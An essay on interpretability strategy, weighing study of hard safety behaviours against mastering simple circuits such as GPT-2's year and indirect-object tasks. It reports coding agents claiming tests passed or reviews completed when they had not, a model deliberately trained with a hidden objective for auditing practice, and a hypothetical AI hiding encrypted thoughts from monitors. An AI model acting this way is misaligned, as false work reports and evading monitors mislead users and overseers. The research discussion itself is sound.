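# Whether interpretability should study hard safety-critical behaviours now or master easy ones first

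## What counts as an easy or a hard behaviour, and what is disputed

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its weights (the numbers that training fixes) and its activations (the numbers the network computes for each input). The field has no settled definition, and this one follows *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a position statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Researchers have explained a number of small behaviours in small networks, such as completing a number pattern, in enough detail to test the explanation part by part. They have no comparably complete account of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or the pursuit of a hidden goal, which are the behaviours that matter most for safety. Some researchers would keep working on the easy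 behaviours until their methods are good enough for the hard ones. Others would study the hard ones now and accept partial, messy results.

### Terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one prediction.

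A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as a passage being in French. A circuit is a small set of connected components, such as heads and MLPs, that together produce a behaviour. Features would be easy to find if every neuron represented one concept, but researchers found exceptions, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a few active features that people can hope to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread that evidence and that most neurons are legible as they are.

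A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property. It can pick up information in the network that has no effect on the output, which is why Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, preferred to intervene on the network and watch what changed. One way to intervene is to add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations or subtract it from them to change behaviour. Another is ablation, which disables a component, often by replacing its output with an average. Patching is closely related to ablation, but gives the component a different input from the one the rest of the network receives.

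### An easy behaviour: completing a year

Hanna and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. They prompted it with "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two-digit number it favoured next, where any number above 32 makes sense.

The input pair consists of this sentence and a copy with 1701 in place of 1732. Only two digits differ, so any difference in the activations comes from those digits. The choice of 01 is deliberate. A component that normally favours years after 32 will, on the altered sentence, favour years after 01, and the model starts to make mistakes that a score can register. That score is the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones:

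$$\sum_{y>32} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le 32} p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending $y$. It runs from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 sentences with varying nouns and dates, GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7%. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score without reading the start year at all, so Hanna and colleagues added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. There GPT-2 Small averaged 6.0%, a small number but a positive one.

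The computation takes one forward pass, but the researchers still had to leave out common years such as 1700. GPT-2's vocabulary stores each of these years as a single token, so the model would never write 1700 as "17" followed by "00".

Arithmetic settles whether the model's answer is right. An explanation of how the model produces that answer can't be checked in the same way, but it can be tested. Hanna and colleagues proposed a circuit in which attention heads pass along the start year and four late MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. They then fed the real sentence through the paths of that circuit and the 1701 sentence through everything else. The score was 72.7%, roughly nine-tenths of the original. When they swapped the two sentences, it fell to −36.6%. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how much of the behaviour remains when the model can rely only on the proposed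 circuit. High faithfulness shows that the circuit contains the right parts, but it does not by itself show that the account of what each part does is correct.

### A hard behaviour: reporting tests that never ran

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads their output in a loop, then writes the user a report. Suppose it reports that all tests pass, but the session log contains no test command.

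False reports are common, but the clean case, in which an agent reports an action that never happened, is much rarer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Among 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved, often next to real edits and real passing tests, while 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs and counted three faults together: claiming that tests pass without running any, not mentioning a destructive command, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Google's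 Gemini CLI committed one of these faults in five of eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. A researcher who wants a few hundred examples of the clean case will have to wait for them or provoke them, and provoking them changes the behaviour being studied.

The input pair is already hard to construct. One could take a session in which the agent ran the tests, cut the command and its output from the transcript, and have the model write its report again. The two transcripts would then differ by a whole block of text, whereas the year sentences differed by only two digits. A difference in the activations might reflect the missing output, the shorter context or the oddness of the edited transcript rather than honesty.

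To score a claim, a human or machine reader has to find it, work out what it commits the agent to, and compare that with the log. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied" and announced "All clean." The check had run, but that line did not establish a clean result, and a later run found a formatting error. When two of the researchers independently sorted claims into types, their agreement averaged 0.757 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the 395 initial claims, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not show what had happened. The team's automated detector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in ordinary reports, compared with 60% when the same model was simply asked to look for them.

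The computation is far longer. Yang and colleagues measured the work needed to resolve a disputed claim after the user objected, which is only the last part of a session. The median was 22 model responses, 19 tool calls and about 5,300 output tokens. Each token required its own forward pass and depended on the tokens before it.

The log provides ground truth on whether the agent's claim was false, but not on why the agent made it. The agent may have lost track of what it had run during a long session. Training may have rewarded reports that end with this sentence, so that the agent now writes it out of habit. Or the model may represent, as it writes, that no test ran and that the user will accept the work anyway. The log would be the same in all three cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for systematic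 attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, and applying that label requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

Benchmark designers have run into the same limit, which does not arise in the example of the year 1732. Under the rules of *DecepEval* (2026), an agent that saw only passing tests and described them accurately has made an implementation error, not a deceptive report, even if hidden tests later fail. *DecepEval* also acknowledges that hidden checks can show the state of the code but not whether the agent knew of a defect. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) adds that a report can be honest but false, if the agent faithfully reports a mistaken judgment, or true but dishonest, if it contradicts the agent's own judgment.

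### Three kinds of difficulty

The two examples also differ in the model and the standard of explanation. GPT-2 Small is tiny and anyone can download it, whereas the commercial coding agents run on far larger models whose weights outsiders mostly cannot inspect. Hanna and colleagues wanted a circuit that would still work when the rest of the network was fed the wrong input, while someone investigating a false report might be satisfied with a probe that flags it. Researchers can therefore raise or lower the difficulty of the behaviour, the difficulty of the model it occurs in and the strictness of the explanation independently.

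Work on answers under "harm pressure" studies a safety-relevant behaviour in a format as easy as the year task. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1%. The two prompts differ by only that sentence, and the answer is scored as a single letter. They traced the drop to a refusal feature that kept attention heads from picking up the correct option, and subtracting that feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The model was large and the behaviour mattered, but the explanation had to meet a fairly modest standard, which was that an intervention could undo the effect. There is also doubt about what the behaviour is. Guessing would score about 50%, so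 one cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the model was withholding answers on purpose or had lost access to them.

Researchers can also make a hard behaviour easier to study by deliberately training a model to have it. For a practice audit, Anthropic had one team train a model with a hidden objective of pleasing the reward model (the network whose scores guide training), and asked four other teams to find the root cause of its odd behaviour. Hidden goals are among the hardest behaviours to study, but in this case the first team knew the answer. However, a goal that researchers install may not resemble one that arises by itself.

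A hard behaviour can also be made easier to study by redefining it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoid judging intent by counting only whether an agent's final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do. They asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent never saw a line of at least one file, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review. These figures reliably measure false statements, but they don't measure intent, which is why people wanted to look inside the model in the first place.

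Researchers can also keep the behaviour easy and tighten the standard for explaining it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes how his team trained new models with few internal connections, then explained simple behaviours in them with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The team used a stricter ablation test than earlier circuit work had, but on models that were easier to interpret. Cammarata's claim about neurons covers much larger models, with up to trillions of parameters, but meets a lower standard, because saying what a neuron responds to falls well short of explaining a behaviour.

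If a method succeeds on year completion in GPT-2 Small and fails on false reports in a frontier agent, both the model and the behaviour have changed, so the failure may have nothing to do with deception. To attribute the failure to the behaviour, someone would have to try the same method on an easy behaviour in the same large model.

### The positions

The build-up approach starts with behaviours and models simple enough for strict tests, and moves to harder ones as the methods improve. Gao, who speaks personally and not for OpenAI, clearly supports this approach. Gao's goal is to understand networks fully, and Gao argues that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to get to an interpretable GPT-2. This progression is from simpler to more complex models at least as much as from easier to harder behaviours.

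The direct approach starts from the safety problem. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering, picks a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones, and tries the simplest method first. One of its suggested proxy tasks, detecting when an AI lies about having faked tests, is almost exactly the hard example above. The team leaves GPT-2 Small out of the settings it recommends for open-ended exploration, and expects stronger justification for projects that use it.

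Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a position somewhere between these views. Nanda and colleagues describe his team as starting from an interesting behaviour in a current model and exploring freely, with objective tasks useful mainly as a check at the end. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved from decomposing whole networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic science on how models think and generalise.

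None of these researchers wants the others to stop. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and their advice is for the next person choosing a project. What that person should do depends largely on questions of fact. One is whether lessons from small models carry over to larger ones. Gao expects motifs to recur, while Nanda and colleagues suspect that much of what people find in small models is quirks. Another is how complete an explanation can get, given that networks partly compensate when a researcher removes a component. Gao allows that full understanding may be impossible. It is also unclear whether a fix that works without full understanding will keep working on later models, and whether anyone can tell a true account of a hard behaviour from a plausible one. Doubts on that last point come partly from researchers who favour studying hard behaviours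 now, since Nanda also co-wrote the paper on why deception detectors are so difficult to evaluate.

The remaining question is how soon the research should be useful. Nanda and colleagues want their work to help within about ten years. They particularly value results within two to five years, because they think human-level AI could plausibly arrive that soon. They would still favour quick feedback if such AI were twenty years away.

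## The argument for mastering easy behaviours first

One can lay out the case for the build-up approach as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have to validate a method on cases where they can check the answer.
2. Components and motifs (patterns of connection that repeat within a network) that researchers find in simple cases recur in complex ones.
3. The skills and tools that researchers develop on easy behaviours carry over to hard ones.
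4. Researchers may not notice when their explanation of a hard behaviour is wrong.

Therefore researchers should master easy behaviours before they move to hard ones.

The argument for mastering easy behaviours first depends on the risk that errors go unnoticed. If a wrong explanation of deception soon became obvious, researchers could start with deception and learn from their mistakes, and practising on number patterns would only delay them. Validating methods on checkable cases reduces the risk of unnoticed error only if a method that works on easy behaviours is more likely to work on hard ones, so the argument also depends on tools carrying over. It does not strictly depend on motifs recurring. A chemist can calibrate a balance with brass weights and then weigh something that contains no brass. Recurring motifs would make the work faster, because each circuit would give researchers a head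 start on the next.

Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. On this argument, researchers need cases where they can check the answer, but some hard behaviours also meet that requirement. For example, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which is a hard behaviour, and the team that trained it knew the answer. The premises also support validating a method before trusting its results, but researchers can study hard behaviours now and treat the findings as provisional until the method is validated. Concluding that easy behaviours should come first also requires assuming that there is enough time, and that early work on hard behaviours would teach researchers less than the same effort on easy ones.

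### How a wrong explanation goes unnoticed

A network computes many things that correlate with any plausible guess about it, so even a wrong guess can seem well supported. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the long-term aims of Anthropic's interpretability research, gives an example from image models. These models contain dog-head detectors, but the layers just before them already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A probe trained on one of those earlier layers will therefore seem to reveal a dog-head detector that only exists in a later layer. A probe for lying could go wrong in the same way, by picking up things that usually accompany lies in the training examples.

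Standard methods can also produce explanations when there is nothing to explain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. AI researchers have used probes, SAEs and even causal analyses to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives.

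A random network is an easy control to run, for a deception probe as much as for a year-completion circuit. But it would not expose the dog-head mistake, because the snout and fur detectors exist only in the trained network. Exposing that mistake requires working out what the layer computes, which is much more feasible for recognising a dog's head than for lying.

Researchers can miss errors in easy cases too. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back out. This became the original example of superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated features into the same ones. The circuit was small enough to recheck, and Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that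 combination and that the circuit was ordinary generalisation. Cammarata offers the wider argument as a working hypothesis. If Cammarata is right about this circuit, a mistake about a car detector went uncorrected for about seven years and helped persuade much of the field that it had to untangle networks before studying them.

### Olah's case for foundations

Olah defended working from the bottom up in a May 2023 note, written when the Anthropic team was concentrating on superposition and had little to show on safety. In this approach, researchers start with features and weights, move on to circuits, and only then study larger structures. Claims about how a small enough circuit behaves become questions of mathematical reasoning. Olah hoped that researchers could, with enough effort, break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits. They would not do this every day, just as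 programmers rarely think in machine instructions but can examine them to settle what a program does. Olah wanted interpretability to have a similar level to fall back on.

Large models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, so nobody could study them one at a time. Olah hoped that features come in families. Some image features differ only in orientation, size or hue, and some neurons in language models seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language. Someone who understands how a family varies doesn't have to study every member, just as a person can understand a large database without reading every entry. However, most of the evidence came from image models, because superposition had made similar structure hard to find in language models.

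Olah also expected at least some features and circuits to recur across networks, so each discovery would give researchers a starting point for understanding future models. According to an earlier paper that Olah co-wrote and quotes in the note, circuits research would still be possible without this recurrence, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

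The ultimate aim was to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing cannot establish such a claim, because it only samples a model's behaviour, while the claim covers every situation, including those unlike any in the tests. Olah suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, and so let them say something about all of a model's behaviour, though he called this idea vague and highly speculative in the note. The idea explains why he cared about completeness, which researchers don't need if they only want to catch more lies than before.

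Olah doubted that researchers should plan backwards from safety goals while the field was so young, and thought they would learn more by following their own taste and curiosity. The same dispute came up that August, when *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) challenged the usual accounts of how the research would help with safety. Richard Ngo replied under the post that nobody can foresee the uses of a major breakthrough. He cited electricity before anyone knew how it worked and Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical use. These examples come from research that succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the odds for any given programme. They also support following curiosity more than starting with easy behaviours, since a curious researcher might well start with deception.

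Anthropic's team has since moved away from this programme, as Lindsey reported in December 2026. The reasons included a growing need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and a concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. These are reasons for urgency, but they don't answer Olah's warning about misleading evidence, which also applies to the new work.

### Gao's case for full understanding

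Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, days after Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability. In one of the two main arguments, Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and look at its internal state. Without one, programmers add lines that print a few values. Each run gives them a little information, and they can draw the wrong conclusions from it. With a debugger, they often discover that they were making several false assumptions at once.

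When the coding agent reports tests it never ran, the log does not show why, and experiments on its behaviour would separate the possible explanations slowly, if at all. A researcher who could follow the computation might tell them apart directly. But a network's features come without names, unlike the variables in a debugger, which a programmer has named. The researcher has to label the features, and a wrong label would mislead in the same way as the dog-head probe.

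Gao's other argument is that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should want knowledge that will still apply to it. If they know why a safety technique works, they can better predict which changes would break it. If they don't, they are like someone who fixes software by switching settings until the problem goes away. This argument also counts against the build-up approach, because the more future AI differs from today's models, the less a circuit from an old, small model will resemble anything in it. Knowledge of how to find and test explanations would still be useful, so this part of Gao's case depends more on tools carrying over to future models than on motifs recurring in them.

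The interpretable GPT-1 is meant to supply such knowledge. GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, has about 117 million parameters, which makes it roughly the size of GPT-2 Small. Gao plans to design good measures of interpretability and use them to improve methods until those methods can make a model like this interpretable. Researchers would then look for motifs and use them to make the methods efficient enough for GPT-2. The first methods don't need to be efficient enough for a frontier model, because they are meant to reveal structure without assuming much about it in advance. The largest current models have trillions of parameters, around ten thousand times as many as GPT-1. Repeating the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 will not be enough to reach models of that size unless each step also makes the next one more efficient.

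A commenter on Gao's post would start even smaller, with one-layer models, and understand them fully before moving to two layers and then four. The commenter had drafted a proposal for a research lab to do this. Adding one layer at a time would let researchers see what each new layer makes possible. One example is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. They produce a bump in a language model's error curve during training, and Olah thinks they probably also explain a bump in an early study of scaling, where the networks go from one layer to two.

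Smaller models are not always easier to interpret, however. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who cites that result, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function. Tools and architectures both improved in between, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it weakens the assumption that a one-layer model is the natural place to begin. The 2023 study was more successful as a test of SAEs, a tool that researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme still called valuable in June 2026.

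### Measuring progress towards understanding

Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, which makes it hard to know whether research is getting closer to it. Gao answers that nobody has a precise definition of artificial general intelligence either, and that AI companies have still made rapid progress by improving on imperfect measures. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two kinds of measure:

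- **Feature quality.** Researchers describe when a feature is active, predict its activations from the description alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the description is right, the model should perform about as well as before.
- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if their explanation is correct, a technique known as causal scrubbing. Suppose an explanation of year completion holds that a certain attention head passes on the start year and nothing else. Researchers could then swap in that head's activations from any other sentence with the same start year, and the model's answers should not get worse.

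Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Researchers use weaker tests for now and make progress by moving to stricter ones. Gao admits that this creates a poor incentive, because a circuit that passes a strict test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed a loose test. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more.

Tests like these give researchers quick feedback, but they measure whether an explanation matches the model, and researchers could improve their scores for years without making any model safer. Proponents of pragmatic interpretability judge research by tasks partly to avoid this. Some sceptics of the field still see a place for strict tests. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, they advise researchers either to do something immediately useful or to try to establish the core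 hopes of the ambitious programme. They advise against scaling mediocre explanations up to bigger models, which fits Gao's preference for better explanations of small models.

### Whether full understanding is attainable

Another commenter under Gao's post argued that the goal is out of reach however one defines it. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about an AI, it is impossible, because the AI has absorbed more detail about the world than any person can hold. Perhaps the person could take one question at a time and look up only the relevant details, but to be certain of an answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes it, which again requires knowing the whole network. A weaker goal would be answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but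 thinks that real networks make it difficult, because some compensate when a researcher disables a component, and some contain heads that work against the answer the rest of the network supports. The commenter also asked why such a modest goal should be called "ambitious".

Olah's feature families are a partial answer, since a person can understand an organised system without holding every detail in mind. Hidden structure remains a worry, because an exception could fall outside every family a researcher knows. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a similar objection by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. It adds that biologists seem undaunted by the harder task. Researchers can indeed rerun a network exactly and record every activation, but people designed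 the training process, not the mechanisms it produced. Biologists have also achieved a great deal without a complete account of any animal, which supports partial understanding more than full understanding.

A third commenter gave the better reply, which gives up on completeness and argues that deeper understanding remains useful for longer. Many safety methods find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. A team that understands why the signal appeared can correct the cause, and its methods may be harder to evade. Another commenter described the worst case, in which an AI encrypts its thoughts and a monitor can't read them. A nearly complete account would at least show that a large part of the computation remained unexplained, whereas a probe might detect nothing. This answers the complaint about the word "ambitious" well enough, since it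 describes a difference in what the methods could eventually do, but it does not show that anyone can build them.

The commenter who argued for deeper understanding would call a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Olah was wary of relying on AI labour, because people who use AI to audit AI need a reason to trust the auditor. Easy behaviours could help people check an AI's explanations before relying on them for anything harder.

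A mathematician asked in a comment on the same post whether researchers might explain a model's behaviour on many small sets of inputs without ever finding an explanation that covers them all. That would be a problem for the build-up approach, because researchers could master a hundred behaviours, with a sound explanation for each, and still learn little about the next one.

### Deception in simple environments

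There is also a version of the argument for deception in particular. It starts from three conditions that would together be enough for an AI to deceive people:

- The AI has a goal.
- In its environment, deceiving people is a good way to achieve that goal.
- Nothing in the AI prevents it from finding and carrying out that strategy. An obstacle could be a limited architecture, a tendency of training to favour other strategies, or training against bad behaviour.

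The real world clearly rewards deception at times, but it is uncertain whether an AI has goals and whether anything in it would stop it from deceiving. Researchers can study both questions in a simple environment that rewards deception. Such an experiment can give fairly strong evidence on whether AIs become deceptive, though it cannot settle whether a coding agent wrote a particular false report in order to deceive.

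Something similar happened in a very simple system in 2000, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that paused their replication in the test environment and resumed it afterwards. Ofria made the test harder to detect, and organisms evolved that sped up at random, so some of them passed. The experiment shows that selection can produce behaviour that evades a test without anyone intending it, though evolved organisms are a poor guide to how often language models will deceive.

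Finding deception in a simple environment is more informative than not finding it. If none appears, the AI may have been too weak to work out how to deceive, or the environment may have offered too few ways to do so. In a richer environment, an AI could use an outside service to get the result it wants without considering how the service gets it. People could then be deceived even though the AI had not worked out the deception itself. Such options may become easy to find only above a certain level of capability, and tests in a simple environment would not reveal that in advance.

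The harm-pressure experiment applies similar reasoning to a model's internals. Anthropic's researchers chose two-option questions because the behaviour was easy to trigger and measure, and they hoped to learn whether a model reasons in several steps about withholding an answer. They could largely undo the effect by changing one feature. Deception in general may not be so concentrated. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* raises the concern that deception could be so diffuse that no part of the model is deceptive. The three conditions make this easy to imagine, because an ordinary goal and ordinary planning could produce deception wherever it served the goal. A researcher could understand the goal and the planning separately and still miss the deception. The argument from simple environments therefore supports simplifying the setting, but researchers still have to study deception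 in it.

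## How well the easy behaviours are understood so far

The build-up approach assumes that researchers can master easy behaviours, and whether they can depends on what counts as mastery. The minimum standard is to find a circuit that reproduces most of the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. A stricter standard is an account that omits nothing important and correctly predicts what the model will do on new kinds of input. Researchers have met the minimum standard several times but have rarely met the stricter one, and the clearest case comes from a model that they built to be easy to interpret.

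### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 Small does something like this, and with which components.

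They scored the model by the difference between its logits for the two names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John in a typical case, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The task is still popular because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

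Wang and colleagues found the circuit by swapping activations between sentences, with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but made one attention head send a later component the output it would have produced for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the score fell, that connection had carried information the model needed. They started at the model's output and worked backwards:

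1. Three heads near the end copy a name to the output. These "name movers" attend mostly to Mary.
2. Four earlier heads turn the name movers' attention away from John. They pass on which name occurred twice and where it first appeared, and the position has the larger effect.
3. Heads earlier still detect the repetition. Some look back from the second John to the first. Others are induction heads, which rely on heads that record the preceding token and reach the same result by a different route.

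This matches the simple procedure fairly well, but the model also contains parts that nobody would have designed. Two heads make the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues guess that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. When they disabled all three name movers, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead. The circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, including eight of these backups.

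To measure faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's score. However, a smaller circuit without the backups or the two opposing heads did about as well, so this number could not show that they had found everything. They therefore added a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of components in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model in the same way, so that this gap stays small for every choice of $K$:

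$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

The gap was small when they chose $K$ at random or removed one whole kind of head. But when they searched for the worst case, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score, so the circuit was still missing something important.

They also left the MLPs unexplained. GPT-2 Small can still do the task when any one MLP after the first is removed, but it fails when all of them are removed. The description of the heads is also coarse, since each head contains 64 separate channels, as Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

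Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand why it worked. The study was the most detailed of its kind at the time, and it gave researchers a good outline, with known gaps, of how a small model solves a three-step puzzle.

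### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get simpler circuits by changing the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

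The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. One task was to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (an ordinary one, with nearly all its weights in use) that predicted code equally well.

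Gao and colleagues also disabled the rest of the network more thoroughly than Wang and colleagues had. In the 2022 study, a disabled head still produced its average output over sentences with the same structure and different names. That output no longer shows which name is which, but it can still indicate that a name belongs in this position. Gao and colleagues instead averaged over all kinds of Python code from the training data, which removes most of these hints. Conversely, deleting only the circuit's few components from the full model severely damaged its performance. They regard even this validation as imperfect and think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

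The whole quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and is simple enough to check by hand. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

A second circuit provides better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction that would have been hard to guess. To decide whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, so that the model would close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and they were right. Long lists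 caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to be interpretable. This is only one example, but supporters of the build-up approach hope for this kind of result, in which understanding a mechanism in an easy case teaches researchers something true about models they have not analysed.

The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, at about a day's work each, and chose them because they looked simple. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task. Gao acknowledged that neurons and connections picked at random from these models were generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. However, a follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports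 that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

A larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that the method will never produce a frontier model.

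The method also explains only newly trained models, not the existing ones that people worry about. Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, and the dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest that researchers could build such a bridge for a narrow set of inputs involving deception or goal-seeking, without explaining the rest of a frontier model. If that worked, methods developed on easy behaviours could be applied to hard ones well before anyone had an interpretable GPT-2.

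### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has found models that are hard to understand even though they are far smaller than GPT-2 Small. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of them as a challenge to the ambitious side of the field. The models are trained on algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

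GPT-1, which Gao hopes to make interpretable, is about 270,000 times as large as ARC's 432-parameter model. But the two teams had different aims. Gao and colleagues explained how a model closes a quotation, a tiny part of what it does, and could ignore the rest. ARC wanted to account for everything a model does, so it could not choose the parts that looked simple. A team could therefore explain any number of individual behaviours in GPT-1 and still be unable to explain all of a 432-parameter model.

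Hilton thinks that ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Some earlier work has taken the second approach, including studies of small networks that match brackets or do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. But in January 2026, Hilton judged that the field was not close to fully understanding ARC's models.

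Hilton would start with even easier cases than most supporters of the build-up approach would. But if the step from 32 parameters to 432 is already too hard, full understanding is a poor prerequisite for studying deception. The build-up approach is more plausible if mastery means explaining particular behaviours well enough to predict how they fail.

### Cammarata's case that neurons are legible

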